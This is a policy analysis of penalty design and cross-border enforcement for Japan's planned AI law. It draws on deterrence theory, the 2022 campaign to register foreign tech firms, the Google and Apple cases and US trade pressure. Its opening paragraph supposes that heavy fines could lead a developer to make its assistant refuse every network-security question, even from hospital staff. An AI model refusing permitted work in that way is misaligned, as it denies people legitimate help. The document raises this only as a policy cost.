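High fines can make companies too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who might be wrongly found at fault often take excessive precautions. An AI developer might make its assistant refuse every question about network security, including those from hospital staff trying to protect their computers. The developer might also report every minor fault, and officials could then miss the serious ones.

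A higher fine also makes mistakes more costly. Suppose officials investigate every company, wrongly clear 20% of those that broke a rule and wrongly fine 10% of those that obeyed it. If the fine is 100 million yen, companies that break the rule pay 80 million on average, and companies that obey it pay 10 million. The deterrent is the difference, 70 million. Doubling the fine doubles the deterrent, but it also doubles what innocent companies pay on average.

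Both objections are weaker against a fine for defying a specific order, because a court can usually tell whether the company obeyed.

Concealment is a more serious problem. If a bad test result could lead to a very large fine, managers may discourage staff from running the test or writing down the result. The government would then have less chance of imposing the higher fine.

One response is to reduce the fine for companies that report their own failures. Polinsky and Shavell show that the government can set the reduced fine just below the expected penalty for staying silent and lose almost no deterrence. Officials also learn of the danger sooner and may be able to limit the harm. For this to work, a company that hides an incident has to face a larger penalty than it would for the incident alone. If a company already faces the maximum fine for failing to repair its model, destroying the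 evidence adds nothing to what it risks unless that carries a separate penalty.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper, gives another reason why severe punishment can backfire. A government that catches few offenders may not know whether companies are behaving well or inspectors are doing too little. Harsher fines can make it more difficult to get inspectors to work hard, and the weaker monitoring can reduce deterrence by more than the harsher fines increase it. This seems less of a risk in Japan, where a few large companies would attract close attention.

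High fines could favour large companies over small ones. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* found that all suppliers of web technology lost business after the GDPR took effect, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. *GDPR's economic footprint*, published by Amazon, promotes a study by Francesco Decarolis and Cristiana Firullo that links the GDPR to higher costs and lower investment. Amazon has an interest in lighter regulation. Neither source separates the effect of fines from the effect of the rules themselves.

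Supporters of high fines can answer that courts need not impose the maximum. A court can fine a small developer 5 million yen and a large one 100 million yen for the same offence, and a turnover-based cap would build that difference into the law. A small developer still cannot be sure that a court will be lenient, and its investors may plan for the worst case. As in South Korea, though, a lower maximum would not reduce the cost of complying with the rules.

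## Making a fine count against companies based abroad

A fine deters a company only if the state can make it pay, and most of the companies Japan has in mind are based abroad. At the working group's first meeting, members warned that Japanese companies would carry the burden alone if the government could not enforce the law against foreign ones. SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models for the SoftBank group, made the same argument in November. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company asked for rules that work the same way wherever a provider or its servers are located.

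SB Intuitions competes with American developers for Japanese customers, although SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. Its complaint is sound whatever its motives. Suppose a Japanese company and a foreign one offer models with the same weakness, and officials order both to make a repair costing 50 million yen. If officials can collect a fine only from the Japanese company, the foreign one saves 50 million yen by ignoring the order. Raising the maximum fine would increase the pressure only on the Japanese company.

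The working group's draft outline partly addresses this concern, because it would cover any foreign service that people in Japan use "to a certain extent". This scope determines who has the duties, but not how Japan would enforce them. The outline's five subjects for the new law do not include delivering orders abroad, appointing a representative in Japan or collecting fines from foreign companies.

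### From the order to the payment

Japan first needs a law that applies to conduct abroad. A company might train its model in Texas, run it on servers in Singapore and decide in San Francisco to ignore a Japanese order. Japanese law can still apply if the conduct affects Japan. In 2009 the Japan Fair Trade Commission ordered Samsung SDI's Malaysian subsidiary to pay a surcharge of about 1.37 billion yen for its part in a television-tube cartel. The members fixed prices in Southeast Asia and delivered the tubes to factories there, but the factories belonged to Japanese television makers. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the surcharge in December 2017.

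The privacy law is a closer model for the AI bill. Until April 2022, Japan's privacy regulator could give foreign companies only advice and recommendations. An amendment then let it demand reports from them and issue orders, with penalties for refusal. The AI bill could include the same powers. It should also state that a company based abroad commits an offence if it disobeys an order, because the Penal Code generally applies only to offences committed in Japan.

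Officials then have to deliver the order. Sending it abroad can count as exercising state power in another country, so Japan usually needs that country's consent. Handing it to a representative in Tokyo is much easier.

Some Japanese laws let regulators deliver a document by public notice if a company refuses to accept it. In 2008 the Fair Trade Commission demanded information from BHP Billiton, an Australian mining company that was trying to buy its rival Rio Tinto. BHP would not accept the written demand, so the commission posted a public notice, which counts as delivery after six weeks when the recipient is abroad. BHP abandoned the takeover that November for commercial reasons, and the commission closed the case. A six-week wait may be acceptable in a merger review, but it is too long if an AI system is helping criminals break into hospitals.

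Evidence is also harder to get from companies based abroad. Japanese officials cannot inspect an office in California without American permission, and a sales office in Tokyo is unlikely to hold the results of a model's safety tests. The on-site inspections that Faisal describes would therefore be less useful against a foreign developer than against a Japanese one. Officials would have to rely on demands for information, so the size of the separate fine for refusing those demands is especially important for foreign companies.

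Officials need less help to show that a company disobeyed a narrow order. For example, if they told it to block a certain kind of request, they can check by sending such a request from a computer in Tokyo.

If the fine is criminal, prosecutors can also ask other governments for evidence. Japan has had treaties on legal assistance in criminal cases with the United States since 2006 and with China since 2008. However, either country can refuse to help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, and ignoring a Japanese order about AI is probably not a crime in either.

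In a criminal case, the court must also be able to reach the defendant. It must deliver the indictment within two months or the prosecution lapses, and Japan's Code of Criminal Procedure does not allow delivery by public notice. A company with nobody in Japan could therefore be very hard to put on trial.

The threat of prison is weaker for people abroad too. The extradition treaty between Japan and the United States covers only offences punishable by more than one year in prison in both countries. Faisal reports a maximum sentence of one year, which would fall just short, so an executive in San Francisco could avoid prison by staying out of Japan. Prosecutors could more easily reach the head of the Tokyo office, but that person may have no control over the model and may have committed no offence.

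Finally, to collect a fine, the state has to find assets it can seize, such as the company's bank deposits in Japan or the payments that Japanese customers owe it. A Japanese subsidiary is a separate company in law, so officials who fine the American parent cannot simply take money from the subsidiary's bank account, though they can try to seize the parent's stake in the subsidiary. A branch office is simpler because it has no separate legal identity and the foreign company is directly liable for what it does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Summary Update on Enforcement of Commercial Registration System for Foreign Companies*.

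### Why foreign courts would not collect the fine

If a company had no property in Japan, the government could not normally ask a court in the company's home country to collect the fine. American courts have followed this rule since at least 1825, when Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that no country's courts carry out the penal laws of another. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court said that a law is penal if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensates a person who has suffered harm.

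The usual justification for refusing to enforce foreign fines is that a fine carries out a state's own policy. If American judges collected these fines, they would have to enforce policies that Americans had not chosen, or decide which governments' policies deserved their help. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, excludes fines and other penalties from its statute on recognising foreign judgments.

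Japanese courts take a similar view. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court refused to enforce the punitive damages in a Californian judgment because their purpose was to punish the defendant. Japan can therefore hardly expect American courts to enforce its fines.

Other countries would probably also refuse to enforce a surcharge, since its purpose is likewise to enforce public policy. Inside Japan, it would be easier to use than a criminal fine, because it needs no prosecution and the Fair Trade Commission can deliver the order by public notice. If a company doesn't pay, the commission can collect the money the way tax officials collect unpaid tax. The AI bill would need its own provisions for all of this.

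A criminal fine still has some advantages over a surcharge. Prosecutors can use the treaties on evidence, and a conviction may do more damage to a company's reputation. These advantages matter most for a company that already has an office and customers in Japan. For a company that has neither, the surcharge is the better choice, although it too has little effect unless the Japanese authorities can reach the company's money.

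### What a larger fine would change

OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in April 2024, and Anthropic opened one in October 2025. Google has been in Japan for more than two decades. All three have staff, business customers and revenue there, so Japan could probably collect a fine of 100 million or 300 million yen from any of them. A larger fine would increase the pressure on these companies almost as much as on a Japanese developer.

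DeepSeek, by contrast, has no publicly known office or subsidiary in Japan, though Faisal lists the Chinese company among those the amendment would cover. People use its chatbot through a website or an app, often without paying. In February 2025 Japan's privacy regulator warned the public that DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China, where the data was subject to Chinese law. The regulator did not fine the company or order it to do anything.

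A larger fine would change little for such a company. Clearview AI, an American firm with no office in the European Union, built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch regulator added 30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it. The Dutch regulator said that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct, and that it would look into holding the directors personally liable.

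DeepSeek has nevertheless responded to a foreign regulator without being fined. South Korea's privacy regulator questioned it in early 2025 about how it handled personal data. In February, DeepSeek appointed a domestic agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app. Downloads resumed at the end of April, after the company revised its privacy terms.

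DeepSeek took the opposite position in Italy. It told the Italian privacy regulator that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025, the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's responses to the two countries came within a few weeks of each other, and neither country had fined it, so the size of a fine cannot explain why it cooperated with only one of them.

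Apple and Google may have more influence over DeepSeek than a Japanese prosecutor does, because they run the main app stores and have offices in Japan. The accounts of the Japanese bill don't mention a power to have an app removed from the stores. Such a power would matter more against DeepSeek than a tenfold increase in the fine, but it would not stop people from using the website. Officials would also need to limit it to serious cases to avoid cutting off a useful service over a minor dispute.

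Removing the app would also leave in place any copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that people and companies had already downloaded. If nobody knows who developed an open-weight model, Japan cannot send the developer an order, so the size of the maximum fine makes no difference. Some of the planned duties don't suit these models either. Faisal reports that providers of AI with offensive cyber abilities would have to verify their users, but a developer cannot verify people who run a copy on their own machines.

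Japan could still regulate a company that offers the model to the public as a service. Even if the company did not train the model, it can filter requests, keep records and stop the service. A larger fine would have an effect here, but it would fall mostly on companies with a presence in Japan, which SB Intuitions wanted to avoid. That outcome is easier to defend in this case because the company chose to offer a model with no developer behind it, but a small business might not have the expertise to make the model safe.

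### The 2022 campaign to register technology companies

Japan has already tried to make foreign technology companies comply with a law backed by very small fines. The Companies Act requires a foreign company that does business continuously in Japan to register and appoint at least one representative who lives there, but many large technology companies had not done so. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Google, Microsoft registered in Japan as foreign tech firms* (2022) reported that the Justice Ministry wanted them to register so that victims of online defamation could take action more easily.

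Registration gives victims someone in Japan who can receive court papers. Without it, a person trying to identify the author of a defamatory post might struggle even to work out which company to name, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *Google, Meta and other Big Tech companies required to register headquarters* (2022) explains.

The maximum fine for failing to register was 1 million yen. It applied to the company's representative or manager in Japan, so if a company had appointed neither, officials might have had no one to fine. A second fine, for doing business without registering, was between 60,000 and 90,000 yen, the same two amounts Morrison Foerster's guide gives for the registration tax. A company that stayed unregistered therefore risked a fine about as large as the tax it had avoided.

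Clifford Chance thought the low fines partly explained why so many companies had not registered. Registration could expose a foreign company to Japanese corporate tax, which could cost much more than the fine, and registered companies also had to publish financial statements. According to Silicon UK's *Japan ‘Seeking Fines’ On Tech Giants Over Domestic Registration*, some officials believed that certain companies had deliberately avoided registering.

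The campaign began at the end of 2021 with a general notice to foreign telecommunications companies, which Baker McKenzie's *The Ministry of Justice's recent notice to tech giants may affect tax* describes. The ministries then sent individual letters and warnings, and requested fines.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2022 | Two ministries write to 48 foreign companies, asking them to register or explain why they have not |
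| June 2022 | The Justice Ministry warns 42 companies that they face fines unless they comply by 13 June |
| End of June 2022 | The ministry asks the Tokyo District Court to fine seven companies |
| 7 and 11 July 2022 | Google and then Microsoft register |
| 22 August 2022 | A further deadline passes, and the ministry decides to seek fines against seven more companies |

By 23 August, 28 of the 48 companies had registered or applied to do so, according to a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Facebook parent Meta, TikTok meet deadline to register in Japan* (2022). One of the first seven companies facing a fine had also filed its papers. The companies that had neither complied nor faced a request for a fine told the communications ministry they would end their telecommunications business in Japan.

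In April, Meta told Nikkei that it was "not in continuous business in Japan", although millions of people there used Facebook and Instagram. It had registered by August, after talks with the Justice Ministry.

### What made companies comply

The fine alone cannot explain why Google, Microsoft and Meta registered, because one million yen was far too little to matter to them. They were probably more concerned about open conflict with a government that regulated much of their business. The ministry had also moved from a general notice to letters to each company that set a deadline, and those that refused faced a court case.

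Morrison Foerster's guide also says that anyone who carries out transactions for an unregistered foreign company can become personally liable, together with the company, for the resulting obligations. An employee signing a contract in Tokyo therefore had a reason to want the company to register. It is impossible to tell how much this liability mattered compared with the publicity.

The campaign offers some support for moderate fines. But registration was a simple step that anyone could check, like adding a button to a cookie banner, so the campaign is weak evidence about whether companies would obey orders to withdraw a profitable AI model. In August, 20 of the 48 companies were still unregistered, and some companies chose to give up part of their business in Japan rather than register.

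The officials also had the advantage of an existing list, because all 48 companies had notified the communications ministry under the Telecommunications Business Act. Since April 2021, that law has required foreign telecommunications companies to name a representative or agent in Japan, and the ministry can publish the names of those that break it. The list left out companies that had never notified the ministry.

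An AI chatbot may not count as a telecommunications service, because its users exchange messages with the provider and not with one another. The AI law would need its own list of companies. The government could create one through the designation of "specified service providers" that Faisal describes, and could require each designated company to name a representative in Japan, as South Korea does for some foreign companies. Officials could then deliver an emergency order the same day.

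The Fair Trade Commission's order against Google shows how Japan can act against foreign companies within its reach. On 15 April 2025, after an investigation that began in October 2023, the commission ordered Google to stop requiring phone makers to preinstall its search and browser apps in return for access to its app store. It was the commission's first such order against an American technology giant. Google said it regretted the decision and that phone makers chose its products freely.

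The order came with no fine, because the Antimonopoly Act has no surcharge for that kind of violation. Google had to change its contracts and appoint an outside monitor for five years. If it disobeys the final order, it can be criminally fined up to 300 million yen. The planned AI penalties would work in much the same way. Five years of outside monitoring could also be useful for AI safety, because a monitor with access to the company's records in California could see evidence that Japanese officials could not collect.

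Japan's smartphone competition law offers some evidence for much larger penalties. It required Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone, which was expensive for the company, and set a surcharge of 20% of the relevant Japanese sales for violations. Apple announced the changes on 17 December 2025, the day before the law came fully into force. The surcharge probably mattered, because Apple had long resisted such changes elsewhere. But Apple had already been forced to make similar changes in Europe, which made it easier to comply in Japan.

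Companies also respond to the threat of losing a market. In August 2024 the social network X closed its office in Brazil and refused to name a legal representative. Fines had not changed its behaviour, but after a Supreme Court judge blocked the service in Brazil, X appointed a representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines. Brazilians could use it again from 8 October.

Japan is unlikely to block foreign AI services. When the government asked internet providers to block sites with pirated comics in 2018, lawyers objected that blocking would violate the constitutional protection of private communications, and a plan for a blocking law then stalled. Japan could more realistically name the companies publicly, have their apps removed from app stores and exclude them from government contracts.

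### American objections to rules for technology companies

The United States could make foreign companies harder to regulate even if Japan solves the legal problems. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Donald Trump described foreign fines on American technology companies as a form of extortion and told officials to consider tariffs in response. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies.

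South Korea has already made promises under this pressure. In a November 2025 joint statement on trade and security, it and the United States committed to ensuring that digital laws did not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The statement mentions online platforms and network fees but not AI. It does not rule out fines, but American companies could cite it if Seoul proposes a higher cap for its AI Basic Act.

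Japan also has reason to be careful, because in 2025 it negotiated the American tariff on its cars down from 27.5% to 15% and would not want to reopen those talks over a fine. Its digital trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2020, bars either country from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling software. Regulators may still require the code for a specific investigation if they protect it from disclosure. A demand for records after a serious incident should fit within that exception, but a rule requiring every developer to hand over its code before launching a model would not.

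None of the press accounts of the November outline reports an American objection to the plan, though an objection could still come once the government publishes the bill. Anyone arguing that Japan was singling out American companies could cite the Jiji report that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

Japan's best reply is that the criteria don't depend on nationality. IT之家, citing Kyodo, reports that they are performance and the number of users in Japan. A Japanese or Chinese company that met them would have the same duties, which is what Google asked for at the November hearing.

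This reply is persuasive only if the thresholds are based on danger. American groups have complained that the smartphone law applies only to Apple and Google, even though its text names no nationality. If the AI law covered models from three American companies but left out a Japanese model with the same abilities, the same complaint would be fair. The government could reduce this risk by publishing the thresholds and the reasons for them before it designates any company.

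Japan can also point out that California and New York have their own laws for developers of the most advanced models, with higher fines than the one reported for Japan. This comparison may not convince the US federal government, which has opposed state AI laws, but it makes such rules harder to describe as foreign hostility to American companies.

The size of the fine also affects the trade risk. A fine of 100 million or 300 million yen is unlikely to start a dispute between governments, but a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would look much more like the European fines Trump has objected to. If Japan wants a penalty that grows with the company, a share of Japanese sales would be easier to defend than a share of worldwide turnover. It would also be easier to collect, because a company with large sales in Japan is more likely to have money there.
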